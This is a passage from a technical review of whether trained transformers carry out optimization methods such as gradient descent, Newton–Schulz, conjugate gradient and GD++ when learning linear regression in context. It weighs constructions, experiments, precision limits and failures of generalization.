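Each layer adds α_ℓR_ℓ/n to the tokens instead of its own attention output. If the attention output is a gradient step and the two coefficients are constant, this is heavy-ball momentum. A second version keeps a separate register for every layer, so the network can sum all past gradients with any fixed coefficients. Dutta and Sra state this result for diagonal-matrix coefficients. However, their memory weights rescale entries of the stored tokens, not coordinates of the gradient, so the match is exact only when each coefficient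 is a scalar.

Dutta and Sra also prove that a Memformer can implement conjugate gradient, but α_ℓ and γ_ℓ are weights and cannot depend on the prompt's residuals, so values that reproduce conjugate gradient on one prompt will generally be wrong for the next. They acknowledge this and call the trained version "CGD-like".

In experiments, four-layer Memformers without preconditioners did about as well as conjugate gradient, and those with learned preconditioners often did better. The prompts had 20 examples in five dimensions, and the covariance stayed the same throughout each training run, so the preconditioners could store information about it that conjugate gradient never received. Conjugate gradient would also have been exact after five steps, but the Memformers had only four layers. The memory may not help the final answer much, since layers without it can match the Chebyshev method at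 the last layer if each has its own step size. Momentum mainly improves the intermediate predictions.

True conjugate gradient needs inner products and division during the forward pass. Ma and colleagues construct both for softmax transformers, along with other basic linear algebra operations. An inner product or an elementwise division takes one layer, and multiplying a matrix by a vector takes two. At these counts, a step of conjugate gradient would take about six layers, so the 20 steps that guarantee an exact answer in 20 dimensions would take about 120 layers.

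The proofs use the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some MLP is accurate enough but doesn't limit its width. They also combine very large and very small weights to make softmax behave linearly, which requires high numerical precision. In training experiments, Ma and colleagues report that the network learns the iterative logic of classical solvers and finds update strategies that converge faster. If these strategies reach a lower loss than conjugate gradient with the same number of multiplications by S, the network has learned something other than a Krylov method, since no Krylov method can do that.

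### BFGS and L-BFGS

There appears to be no published construction of BFGS or L-BFGS for a transformer. Fu and colleagues use both only as baselines to compare with trained networks.

A transformer could probably implement BFGS with the operations mul, aff and div. If BFGS stores the inverse of its curvature estimate, each update needs only matrix products, sums and division by scalars. This would probably take a fixed number of layers per step and a width proportional to d², as for Sherman–Morrison. L-BFGS would need less width but more layers, because it processes its stored steps in sequence. On least squares, a conjugate gradient construction already reproduces the predictions of BFGS with exact line search and an identity starting matrix.

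### Closed-form least squares through layer normalization

With a single input variable, least squares needs no iteration. For a query u, the prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. The only hard part is dividing by V. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, builds this formula into a network with two layers of linear attention, two heads per layer and only four numbers per token.

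The first layer subtracts the means. The second layer computes C and V and places them in a vector (V, s, −s, −V), where s is a very small multiple of C times the token's centred input. This vector has mean zero and standard deviation almost exactly V/√2, so layer normalization turns s into √2·s/V. With V = 2 and s = 0.01, the second entry becomes 0.00707. The output weights then scale the result back up. As with GeLU multiplication, the method works only if some numbers are tiny, so some weights have to be extremely large.

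This version also includes the query in the averages, with a label of zero, so the result is accurate only for long prompts. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) removes this limitation with a mask that leaves the query out of the sums.

These papers offer some evidence that networks learn the formula in training. The first reports that a trained network mainly used the construction, though the follow-up reports that the construction did not fully explain that network. Hagiwara finds that the trained network with the mask does use the construction, after allowing for different weights that compute the same function.

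The training setup favoured this outcome. The target was the least-squares prediction itself, and an ℓ1 penalty pushed as many weights as possible to zero, which suits such a compact solution. With more input variables, the network would have to invert a matrix instead of dividing by one number, so the method doesn't extend directly to that case.

### Layers with a solver built in

Instead of looking for weights that make ordinary layers solve a regression, designers can put the solver into the layer. The mesa-layer does this, treating the keys as inputs and the values as labels. With H = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ and G = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, linear attention outputs Gq for a query q, and the mesa-layer outputs

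G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

where Λ is a learned diagonal penalty. This is the ridge regression prediction, in one layer. (The full version also has gates that give older tokens less weight.)

The original mesa-layer used recursive least squares, which updates its solution one token at a time. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replace this method because it becomes numerically unstable when the layer forgets older tokens, and because it can't process a sequence in parallel, which makes training slow. MesaNet instead runs conjugate gradient on the equation (H + Λ)q* = q and outputs Gq*. Most of the computation in each step is multiplying H by a vector, which is a linear-attention operation, so existing fast code can do it. With zero steps, the layer reduces to ordinary gated linear attention.

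This differs from running conjugate gradient on the regression loss because the coefficients here depend on the keys and the query but not on the values. If the solver stops early, the output is still linear in the labels but not in the query.

Several related layers have weaker optimizers built in. DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the squared error of the latest token, and Titans adds momentum. Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to a billion parameters on text. Their speed tests at that size used 15 or 30 conjugate gradient steps per layer. The MesaNets predicted held-out text better than DeltaNet and other recurrent models with the same overall design, and at least as well as transformers, though they were worse than transformers at recalling details from the prompt. So an exact regression solver is useful inside a language model. But the researchers programmed the solver,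 and training only determined which regression problems it solves, so its success isn't evidence of which algorithm an ordinary transformer learns.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Method | Cost | Architecture | Built or learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | Fixed number of layers per example; width of order d | Softmax attention, GeLU MLP | Built; trained networks match least squares in output only |
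| Ridge regression by Sherman–Morrison | 14 layers for one example; width of order d² | The same, with division by layer normalization | Built; trained networks match ridge in output only |
| Newton–Schulz, 2023 version | 13 layers per iteration | Looped transformer that imitates a computer | Built |
| Newton–Schulz, Fu and colleagues | k + 8 layers for k iterations; width of order d | Full ReLU attention, MLP | Built |
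| Newton–Schulz, Giannou and colleagues | T + 3 layers for T iterations; width 4d + 3 | Linear attention | Built; trained models fall between second and third order |
| Newton's method for logistic regression | 11 + 2k layers per step; width of order d/ε⁴ | Linear attention, ReLU MLP | Built; trained networks approximate the solution |
| Normalized gradient descent for classification | 1 layer per step; width 2d | Softmax attention | Learned from a gradient-descent teacher, then looped |
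| Momentum and other fixed sums of gradients | 1 layer per step, plus memory | Linear attention with registers | Learned, with the update rule built in |
| Conjugate gradient | About 6 layers per step; no limit on MLP width | Softmax attention, MLP | Built; unclear whether the trained version is conjugate gradient |
| BFGS and L-BFGS | Unknown | None | No construction found |
| Closed-form least squares, one input variable | 2 layers; width 4 | Linear attention, layer normalization | Learned, with an ℓ1 penalty and least-squares targets |
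| Ridge regression in a mesa-layer | 1 layer, with a solver running inside | Purpose-built layer | Programmed |

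## Do trained standard transformers converge like Newton's method?

The main evidence about ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, comes from Fu and colleagues (first released in 2023, published at NeurIPS 2024). They trained GPT-2-style networks on linear regression and compared them layer by layer with known optimizers. They concluded that the network converges about as fast as Newton–Schulz iteration and exponentially faster than gradient descent. Their measurements make it very unlikely that each layer performs one gradient step, but several other algorithms fit the measurements about as well as Newton–Schulz does.

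### How the comparison works

The experiments use Garg and colleagues' set-up, a transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads that receives up to 40 examples per prompt, with 20-dimensional inputs and no label noise. The transformer predicts each label from the examples before it, so a single prompt gives predictions after every number of examples from 1 to 40.

Fu and colleagues froze the trained network, fitted the separate readouts described earlier, and compared each layer's predictions with each optimizer's in two ways:

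- Similarity of errors. The errors that a method makes at the 40 prompt lengths form a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between two methods' vectors, averaged over prompts.
- Similarity of induced weights. This is the cosine between the weight vectors recovered from the two methods' predictions, averaged over prompt lengths.

For each layer, they found the number of optimizer steps with the highest score. This matched count should rise by about the same amount with every layer if the network and the optimizer converge at the same rate, and by larger and larger amounts if the optimizer is much slower.

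The error score mostly reflects short prompts and is a very weak measure of accuracy on long ones. With fewer than 20 examples, even least squares makes errors, and every candidate optimizer shares them. With 20 or more, least squares is exact. A solver with a squared error of 0.001 at every length from 20 to 40, on a scale where predicting zero gives an error of 1, would still have a similarity of 0.999 with least squares.

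### Three iterations per layer

The table gives the matched counts from the published error scores. A range means that the counts in it tied. The last two columns come from a second experiment, described below, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

| Layer | Newton–Schulz | Conjugate gradient | Newton–Schulz, uneven inputs | Gradient descent, uneven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
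| 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 200 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 600–800 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | 18 | 2,300 or more |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 19–21 | 2,500 or more |
| 12 | 21 | 36–40 | 20–21 | 3,000, the most tested |

In the main experiment, the Newton–Schulz count rises from 8 at layer 5 to 20 at layer 9, or three iterations per layer, and then barely changes. Fu and colleagues suggest that the error is already so small by then that training does little to make the last layers continue the algorithm precisely.

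The first two layers don't seem to hold a useful prediction. Their induced weights have almost no similarity to those of any candidate, and their error similarity with a nearly converged solver is 0.51, about the same as predicting zero every time.

At layer 12, the transformer's error similarity is 0.994 with 21 Newton–Schulz iterations and 0.987 with 1,250 gradient descent steps. On the similarity of induced weights, gradient descent is slightly ahead from layer 6 onward, with 0.978 against 0.974 at layer 12. The network's predictions are therefore not clearly closer to Newton–Schulz than to gradient descent, and the case for Newton–Schulz depends on the step counts.

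The figure of three iterations per layer also depends on where Newton's method starts. Fu and colleagues start it from a multiple of S. Starting from a multiple of the identity takes about half as many iterations to reach the small eigenvalues, and by that measure the network would do about one and a half iterations per layer.

### Ill-conditioned inputs

In the second experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the input covariance ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, for a condition number of 100, and drew new random eigenvectors for every prompt. The network's final output was again close to the result of about 21 Newton–Schulz iterations. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge, more than twelve layers could carry out one at a time.

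In the middle of the network, between layers 5 and 7, each layer also gained more here, four or five Newton–Schulz iterations instead of three. Over the same layers, the matching number of gradient steps rose from 200 to at least 2,300.

### Noise, width and recurrent networks

Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with noisy labels, where they applied Newton–Schulz to S plus a ridge penalty. But the noise variance was 0.01 and the label variance was about 20, so this test was close to the noiseless one.

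Networks with 24 layers, or with one head per layer, gave similar results. When the targets were small neural networks instead of linear functions, the matched number of gradient steps again grew exponentially, though the similarity scores were much lower. Fu and colleagues say in slides about the work that how transformers handle such functions "remains a mystery".

They also varied the width of one-head networks. Hidden sizes of 32 and 64 were enough to match least squares in 20 dimensions, but smaller sizes were not. A token with 64 entries is too small to hold a full 20 × 20 inverse, which has 400. The result agrees with their Newton–Schulz construction, whose width is proportional to the dimension, but gradient descent and GD++ need proportional width too, so it doesn't favour Newton–Schulz over them.

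Not every network trained on this task gives these results. Fu and colleagues used the same training for a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. The LSTM's error was much higher than the transformer's, about that of Newton–Schulz after five iterations, and a readout from its first layer did as well as the whole network.

The LSTM was most similar to online gradient descent, which takes one step on each new example and does not return to it. The LSTM's error similarity was 0.954 to online gradient descent and 0.920 to Newton–Schulz, while the transformer's scores were 0.806 and 0.991. When the query repeated one of the 20 examples in the prompt, the LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, as online gradient descent does. Five iterations of Newton–Schulz did equally well on both. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has too little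 memory to do more, whereas attention can access every example.

### What Fu and colleagues claim

Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximately implements some second-order method, not that it runs Newton–Schulz iteration, because BFGS fits too. The number of BFGS steps matched to each layer also rises linearly between layers 6 and 11. According to the title of the 2023 version, transformers learn "higher-order optimization methods". The published title refers to second-order convergence rates, which is closer to what Fu and colleagues measured.

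Fu and colleagues conclude that the network shares the log log(1/ε) rate of Newton–Schulz. This rate describes the second phase of Newton–Schulz, when the number of correct digits doubles with each iteration.

But most of the matched iterations belong to the first phase, whose length depends on κ. On a typical 40-example prompt, κ is about 34, and 14 iterations of Newton–Schulz from S/λmax² leave less than a millionth of ŵ unrecovered. The network already matches 14 iterations by layer 7. The rise from 14 to 21 must come from prompts with close to 20 examples, where κ is often in the thousands. At κ = 5,000, 21 iterations still leave 92% of the slowest component unrecovered, so the digit-doubling phase hasn't begun.

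Fu and colleagues also find that the similarity between the last layer and least squares drops when the number of examples is close to 20, but the similarity between the last layer and Newton–Schulz does not. This may be because neither the network nor Newton–Schulz after 21 iterations has converged with that many examples. They attribute the drop to double descent, a peak in the error of least squares when there are about as many examples as dimensions, but least squares has no such peak when the labels are noiseless.

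### Conjugate gradient and BFGS

Fu and colleagues found that the network converges faster than conjugate gradient and L-BFGS, and take this as further evidence that it uses second-order information. But BFGS and L-BFGS take the same steps as conjugate gradient here if they use exact line search and an identity starting matrix.

The appendix specifies exact line search for conjugate gradient, but no step-length rule or starting matrix for BFGS and no memory length for L-BFGS. The differences between the three methods must therefore come from those settings or from rounding, so they can't show that the network resembles a quasi-Newton method more than a Krylov method.

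The conjugate gradient scores also suggest numerical error. In 20 dimensions, exact conjugate gradient finishes by step 20, so its predictions and scores should not change after that. But the published similarity with layer 12 rises from 0.987 at step 20 to 0.994 by step 40. The counts above 20 in the table therefore describe an imprecise run of conjugate gradient, and the slow convergence there is not inherent to the method.

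The counts for layers 5 to 7 are more reliable because rounding errors have built up less. They go from 4 to 7 to at least 12, so the network does more per layer than one step of conjugate gradient. It is hard to measure how much more in 20 dimensions, because exact conjugate gradient would need at most 20 steps. About ten of the network's layers seem to be useful, so the overall gap could be as small as a factor of two. An exponential gap would only show up in a problem with many more dimensions.

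### What twelve first-order steps could achieve

Gradient descent with a constant step size is a weak baseline, because a network could store a different step size for each layer, or use momentum, and still multiply by S only once per layer. Fu and colleagues didn't include either variant as a baseline, but we can calculate how well each would do.

Suppose the coefficients can depend on the number of examples but not on the prompt's data. For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of S follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. In high dimensions, the lowest average squared error after k steps is then

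1 / (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ)

where r is the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. For k = 1 and r = 2, this gives 0.33, close to the exact value of 0.34 for the best single layer of linear attention on 40 examples.

With 40 examples, ten steps of a first-order method reduce the error to about 0.0005. The network Garg and colleagues trained, which has the same design, reached 0.0006. Its accuracy on full-length prompts is therefore no evidence against its using a first-order method.

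With 20 examples, r is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(k + 1). After twelve steps, the best method with fixed coefficients has an error of about 0.08, while the network's error was 0.02. The method would need about 49 steps to match that. Under the same eigenvalue distribution, 21 iterations of Newton–Schulz leave an error of about 0.025. Comparing the network with the best possible fixed-coefficient method gives better evidence for the main conclusion than the similarity scores do, because they compare it with only one badly tuned example.

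The calculation doesn't cover conjugate gradient, which adapts its coefficients to each prompt and could do better than 0.08 in 12 steps. It also assumes that a layer can multiply by S only once, a limit that doesn't apply to a network that changes its stored inputs from layer to layer, as in GD++.

The shape of the error curve is weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues report that for prompts with more than 20 examples, the error falls superlinearly between layers 3 and 8, so each layer removes a larger fraction of it than the one before. A first-order method with a separate step size for each layer can do this too. In the earlier two-layer example with step sizes 0.128 and 0.460, the first step reduces the largest missing fraction from 1 to 0.87, and the second reduces it to 0.47. The second step removes a larger fraction because its step size is larger.

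### What the two-valued spectrum leaves untested

Drawing new eigenvectors for every prompt rules out a preconditioning matrix stored in the weights, but not stored step sizes, because the eigenvalues of the covariance are always 100 and 1. If S had exactly those eigenvalues, two gradient steps with sizes 1/100 and 1 would solve every prompt, whatever the eigenvectors. Gradient descent needs the 2,000 steps because it uses one constant step size for both eigenvalues.

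Two steps are not enough for real prompts, because sampling spreads the eigenvalues out. With 40 examples, the ten large eigenvalues of S typically range from about 1,000 to 9,000 and the ten small ones from about 5 to 75, so the condition number of S is around 1,700. But there is still a wide gap between the two groups, in the same place for every prompt of that length. A network trained on this distribution can learn coefficients that exploit the gap, whereas Newton–Schulz does not require information about it.

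The design therefore does not show how well the network would perform on eigenvalues spread evenly between the extremes, or on a spectrum that changes from prompt to prompt. The ill-conditioned results include comparisons with BFGS and L-BFGS but not with conjugate gradient, the method that gains most from clustered eigenvalues.

Fu and colleagues also tested only two covariances, with condition numbers κ of 1 and 100. Two points can show that the number of layers needed doesn't grow in proportion to κ, but they aren't enough to distinguish growth proportional to log κ from growth proportional to, say, a small power of κ.

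### Whether the readouts add computation

Each layer's readout is a linear function of the hidden state, so it can't multiply two quantities that depend on the prompt. This means it can't compute w·x from a stored w and a stored x, or carry out an optimizer step.

The readout can, however, rescale and combine predictions already in the hidden state. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 9, ŵ = (1, 1) and a step size of 0.2, two gradient steps give (0.36, 0.36). A readout that multiplies the prediction by about 2.78 gives the exact answer. If every prompt has the same eigenvalues, training the readout will find that factor, and the second layer will appear to have converged. If a hidden state also keeps earlier predictions, the readout can combine them into a better polynomial filter than any the network itself has applied.

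How much this matters depends on how predictable the eigenvalues are. For Gaussian inputs they are fairly predictable at a given prompt length, but the same readout is used for all 40 lengths, which limits how well it can adjust to any one of them. The effect is probably largest in the middle layers, and the argument relies mostly on the counts from those layers. The last layer is much less affected because the network was trained to produce a prediction there. The error of 0.02 at 20 examples comes from the network's own output, so it doesn't depend on retrained readouts.

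The readouts are also evidence that the trained network doesn't use the construction that Fu and colleagues offer as theoretical support. That construction uses the labels only in its last five layers, so linear readouts from earlier layers would have no label information, and their error would stay flat. The trained network's predictions instead improve steadily from layer 3. We would expect this if the network kept a running prediction in the query's token and corrected it at each layer, as GD++ does.

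The proof also requires full attention, but the trained network's attention is restricted to earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to this restricted attention for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, and note that it fails when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Those short prompts account for most of the error score.

### The reply from GD++

Vladymyrov and colleagues offer their theorem about GD++ as a "plausible explanation" of these results. GD++ converges at the same order as Newton–Schulz, so a network could match Newton–Schulz step for step without storing an estimate of the inverse. Fu and colleagues respond, in a footnote to the published version of their paper, that this supports their claim. It does support a claim about the convergence rate, but it also means that we can't tell from the rate which of the two methods the network uses.

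The numbers also agree reasonably well. When κ increases tenfold, GD++ with the constants used earlier needs 2.8 more layers, while Newton–Schulz starting from a multiple of S needs 6.6 more iterations. One layer of GD++ therefore does the work of about 2.3 of these iterations. A network with trained step sizes might get somewhat more out of each layer, which would be consistent with the measured figure of three.

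Linear-attention networks have a similar lead over gradient descent. In experiments with varying label noise, Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a gradient-descent solver needed about 100 iterations to reach the solution of ridge regression with an estimated noise level, while their trained networks typically converged in fewer than 10 layers. These layers only multiply and add, so a network can converge much faster than gradient descent without explicitly inverting a matrix.

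The argument from GD++ weakens the case for Newton–Schulz, but no one has shown that the GPT-2-style network runs GD++ either. Its softmax attention computes GD++ only approximately, and its MLPs could do something else.

### Evidence since 2024

The closest follow-up is Lutz and colleagues (2025), who read the GD++ update from the weights of trained linear-attention networks. They built each training matrix from ten random factors, each with 0.7 times the variance of the one before, so the eigenvalues are spread over a wide range and avoid the problem of two clusters. This makes it more likely that training can find a fast method without help from a gap in the spectrum. But their networks have no softmax or MLPs, so this doesn't replicate the experiment on a standard transformer.

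*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, also from 2025, says it is still unclear whether conclusions about simplified models apply to standard transformers trained end to end. Its reasons are that standard models have extra components and that training may not find an algorithm the network could represent.

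## Do trained transformers keep the precision and generality of a real solver?

On a noiseless least-squares problem, gradient descent can reach whatever accuracy the computer's arithmetic allows, if it takes enough steps. It also works on every problem that meets its conditions. But in standard transformers trained on regression prompts, the error stops falling at some depth and rises sharply on prompts outside the training range. These transformers therefore don't implement an exact solver, though they could be implementing an approximate one.

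### Error stops falling with depth

Jerry Liu, Jessica Grogan and colleagues measured precision in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained standard transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than the same number of gradient descent steps, in line with the rates that Fu and colleagues had measured. But going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference, and the lowest mean squared error was about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit set by rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

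With accurate arithmetic, none of the candidate optimizers would stall at this level. Conjugate gradient, for example, finishes in five steps in five dimensions. So the plateau isn't evidence for one candidate over another. A small flaw is enough to cause it. Suppose a network runs gradient descent, but its layers overestimate Sw by one part in 10,000. It then converges to a weight vector that is too small by one part in 10,000, and the squared error stalls at about 10⁻⁸ of the label variance, however many layers it has.

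### Why softmax attention cannot multiply exactly

Every gradient step multiplies numbers from the prompt together. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer with a single softmax head cannot square a number, or multiply two, exactly for all inputs. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, so its output can't be larger than the largest value. The values are linear in the token vectors, so if the inputs become ten times larger, the output can grow only about tenfold, whereas a square grows a hundredfold.

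This limit holds at any depth. The outputs of softmax attention, residual connections and MLPs with ReLU or GeLU grow at most in proportion to their input once it is large, so the output of a stack of them does too. The least-squares prediction can grow faster, since multiplying both the labels and the query by ten multiplies it by 100. So no standard transformer can match least squares on every prompt, whatever its weights.

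A transformer can still approximate products on a limited range of prompts, for instance with the GeLU formula or the opposed pair of softmax heads described earlier. But accurate multiplication seems hard to learn. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on single operations, two layers were enough to copy numbers or apply a linear map with an error of about 10⁻⁸. With eight layers, the error on multiplication was still about 10⁻⁶, and adding heads or widening the layers helped little.

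### What it took to get near machine precision

Liu and colleagues then tried architectures that can multiply exactly. One was BaseConv, whose layers multiply a linear function of each token by a weighted sum over the sequence. A 100-layer BaseConv network with hand-set weights ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But when they trained BaseConv to solve regression problems end to end, it did no better than a standard transformer, so difficulty with multiplication can't be the only cause of the plateau.

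They therefore made the task easier. A three-layer network received the examples and a current weight vector, and had to output only the gradient. Ordinary training still stalled, and they traced this to noise from the random batches of training problems. Once the error is tiny, different batches push the network's weights in nearly unrelated directions. Their training recipe lowers the learning rate while the batches push in similar directions and raises it when they don't. It also averages successive weight updates, and this alone reduced the error by a factor of up to 100,000.

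With this recipe, both BaseConv and linear attention learned to compute the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. When the researchers put the trained networks inside an ordinary gradient descent loop, the final error was about 10⁻¹². But the researchers supplied the loop and the step size, so the networks had not learned to solve regression themselves. The researchers could train at most four gradient descent steps into a single forward pass, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. Deeper versions needed layer normalization to train stably, and in small networks layer normalization made the error more than 1,000 times worse.

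A plateau at 10⁻⁸ is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network runs, because even networks that could run gradient descent almost perfectly stopped improving when researchers trained them in the usual way.

### Rescaling the labels

Some shifts in the data are unfair tests of generality. For example, gradient descent with a fixed step size diverges when inputs are too large, so a network that fails on larger inputs could still be implementing gradient descent.

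Rescaling the labels is a better test. If every label becomes ten times larger, least squares predicts a value ten times larger. Gradient descent, momentum, Newton–Schulz and GD++ do the same after any number of steps, because their predictions are linear in the labels. So does conjugate gradient, whose coefficients are ratios that don't change when all labels grow together. For all of these methods, the squared error should rise exactly a hundredfold. (The noise-adapting networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues are an exception, since they use the size of the labels to estimate the noise.)

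Liu and colleagues ran this test on a 12-layer transformer by making the hidden weight vectors ten times larger. The squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸ instead of the expected 100. Naim and colleagues found the same kind of failure for polynomials in one variable. As they scaled up the labels in a prompt, the predictions grew much more slowly than the labels.

Naim and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture. They noticed that as a query moves away from the training range, the prediction levels off at a fixed limit regardless of the examples in the prompt. They call this limit a boundary value. Standard transformers apply a final layer normalization just before the output, which rescales the last vector to a roughly fixed length. They prove that this limits the size of any prediction. But a network they retrained without the final normalization failed in almost the same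 way.

The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines after training on coefficients between −1 and 1. The columns show how far the test coefficients range on either side of zero. The last row follows from these ranges.

| Model | ±1 | ±2 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.1 | 36 |
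| Linear attention instead of softmax | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Two attention layers, no MLPs | below 0.005 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 39 |
| No attention and no normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 42 |
| Transformer with a built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |

The second cause they suspect is attention. When they drew the query from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's attention became so concentrated that the query effectively averaged over only 1.8 tokens. But this experiment widened the query's range, while the table's tests change the coefficients. Flattening the attention also didn't help, either in a trained network or throughout training. Linear attention failed too, as did a model without attention that averaged an MLP's output over the examples.

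More likely, the failing models all learned arithmetic that is accurate only near the training scale. The model with built-in ridge regression supports this explanation. Its transformer receives only the inputs, and an exact formula then fits the labels. The model's error rises from 0.0007 to 0.08, close to the hundredfold rise expected in this test.

Training on a wider range moved the point of failure but reduced accuracy on smaller values. When both inputs and coefficients ranged from −5 to 5 in training, the error at ±5 fell from 4.3 to 0.03, but the error at ±1 rose from 0.000009 to 0.01.

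An architecture that multiplies exactly can still lose accuracy when the targets are rescaled. When Liu and colleagues rescaled them, BaseConv run inside a gradient descent loop lost about 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer. Linear attention in the same loop did almost as badly as the transformer, and its answers eventually diverged. Three layers of linear attention compute a polynomial of degree up to 27 in the token vectors, so a tiny unwanted coefficient on a high-degree term could be harmless at the training scale but dominate the output at ten times that scale.

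### Directions missing from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of their scale. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on the usual prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, but projected every input onto a random ten-dimensional subspace. They then tested on inputs from that subspace, from the orthogonal ten-dimensional subspace, and from the full space. Least squares handles all three cases. The transformer matched it reasonably well only in the training subspace, and its error grew steadily as the inputs included more of the orthogonal component. Results were very similar when they restricted the hidden weight vectors instead of the inputs.

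Hill and colleagues correctly conclude that least squares and plain gradient descent, which treat all directions alike, can't explain how these transformers generalize. They conclude the same about similar rules, but that doesn't follow for gradient descent with a learned preconditioner. If the training inputs never leave a subspace, the training loss doesn't depend on what the preconditioner does outside it, so training doesn't correct its errors there.

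In a one-variable test by Naim and colleagues, a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0. Fitting a slope and an intercept by plain gradient descent is equally hard on both intervals. But if the network's preconditioner is the inverse of the average S/n on the first interval, each step on the second interval multiplies part of the error by about −13.

When the training weight vectors all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace, training pushes a network away from ordinary least squares. The best predictor for those prompts restricts w to that subspace, so it needs only 10 examples to find w exactly. Ordinary least squares needs 20, so its training loss would be higher.

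Input components in directions the network never saw in training must still affect its predictions, perhaps because they enter through weights that training never adjusted properly. If the network ignored them, which is the simplest version of this explanation, its errors would match those of least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace. Hill and colleagues made this comparison, and the errors didn't match.

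They also report that least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer on prompts like those used in training, when there are more examples than dimensions. They treat this as a more basic failure, but any optimizer that stops after a dozen steps leaves some error, whereas least squares on noiseless data leaves only rounding error.

Standard transformers can generalize to new weight vectors if training covers enough of them. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 10-layer networks on ten-dimensional regression. They drew each weight vector w from a cap of the unit sphere, the set of unit vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did worse outside the cap, though they beat least squares on short prompts from narrow caps. Networks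 trained on wider caps worked about equally well everywhere on the sphere, and they also worked on shorter weight vectors.

The best possible predictor for a cap never produces a w outside it, so these networks learned something more general than their training required. But they extrapolated less than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere and a 105° cap covers 78%. The networks' error also stayed above zero after ten examples, when least squares is exact.

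### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues also found an internal sign of whether a prompt resembles the training data. For each prompt, they stacked the final residual-stream vectors of all the input tokens into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions along which the token vectors vary most. On prompts like those in training, two directions dominated, and they were nearly the same for every prompt. On other prompts, the vectors varied along more directions, and these changed from prompt to prompt.

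To use this as a detector, they measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched the usual ones and marked a region expected to contain 95% of prompts like those used in training. For the network trained on a subspace, 94% of new prompts from that subspace fell inside the region, compared with 19% of prompts from the orthogonal subspace. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, as expected if the signature depends on what the network was trained on.

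A better match with the usual directions also correlated with lower loss. However, this correlation pools prompts from the training subspace and the orthogonal one, and the two groups differ in both match and loss. It could therefore appear even if the signature did not predict loss within either group.

The signature is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because the network's output is a single number read from the final vector along one fixed direction, and any method that works has to put its answer there. The two directions also don't contain the whole answer. When Hill and colleagues discarded everything outside them, the full-space network's predictions changed by a mean squared 0.09, or about 0.5% of the label variance. That is small, but Garg and colleagues' network had an error of only 0.06% on the same task with 40 examples.

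### When training favors a general solver

The best evidence of transfer comes from small linear-attention models. Von Oswald and colleagues tested these on larger hidden weight vectors, as well as on the larger inputs described earlier. In both cases, a single layer matched gradient descent, and deeper networks largely matched GD++. The match was worse with softmax and layer normalization.

We learn less when a trained linear-attention layer passes the test with larger weight vectors than when a standard transformer does. The layer's prediction is proportional to the labels whatever preconditioner it has learned, so it always responds correctly to rescaled labels.

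*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of iterations used in training can affect generality. It analyses a linear-attention layer that writes an estimate of w, reads it back and improves it k times. The training loss depends only on the final estimate. The prompts are unlimited in length, and the inputs have the same variance in every direction. In training, that variance takes one of two values.

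Suppose these two variances are 1 and 3, and the layer runs twice. With a step size of ½, gradient descent leaves 25% of w missing in both cases, because (1 − ½)² = (1 − 3/2)² = ¼. The layer can learn weights that in effect multiply its answer by 4/3, which makes the answer exactly right on every training prompt. But at a variance of 0.5, two steps leave 56% of w missing, and the same correction produces only 58% of w.

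With more iterations, less of w is missing and the correction gets smaller. The table shows the results of Xue and colleagues' formulas for this example, with an even number of iterations. The error is scaled so that predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Iterations in training | Correction factor | Error on training variances | Error at variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.073 |
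| 8 | 1.004 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 1.00002 | 0 | 0.0001 |

As k grows, the best weights approach those of plain gradient descent, even though the training error stays at zero. The solver still has a stability limit, and in this example it diverges if the variance exceeds 4.

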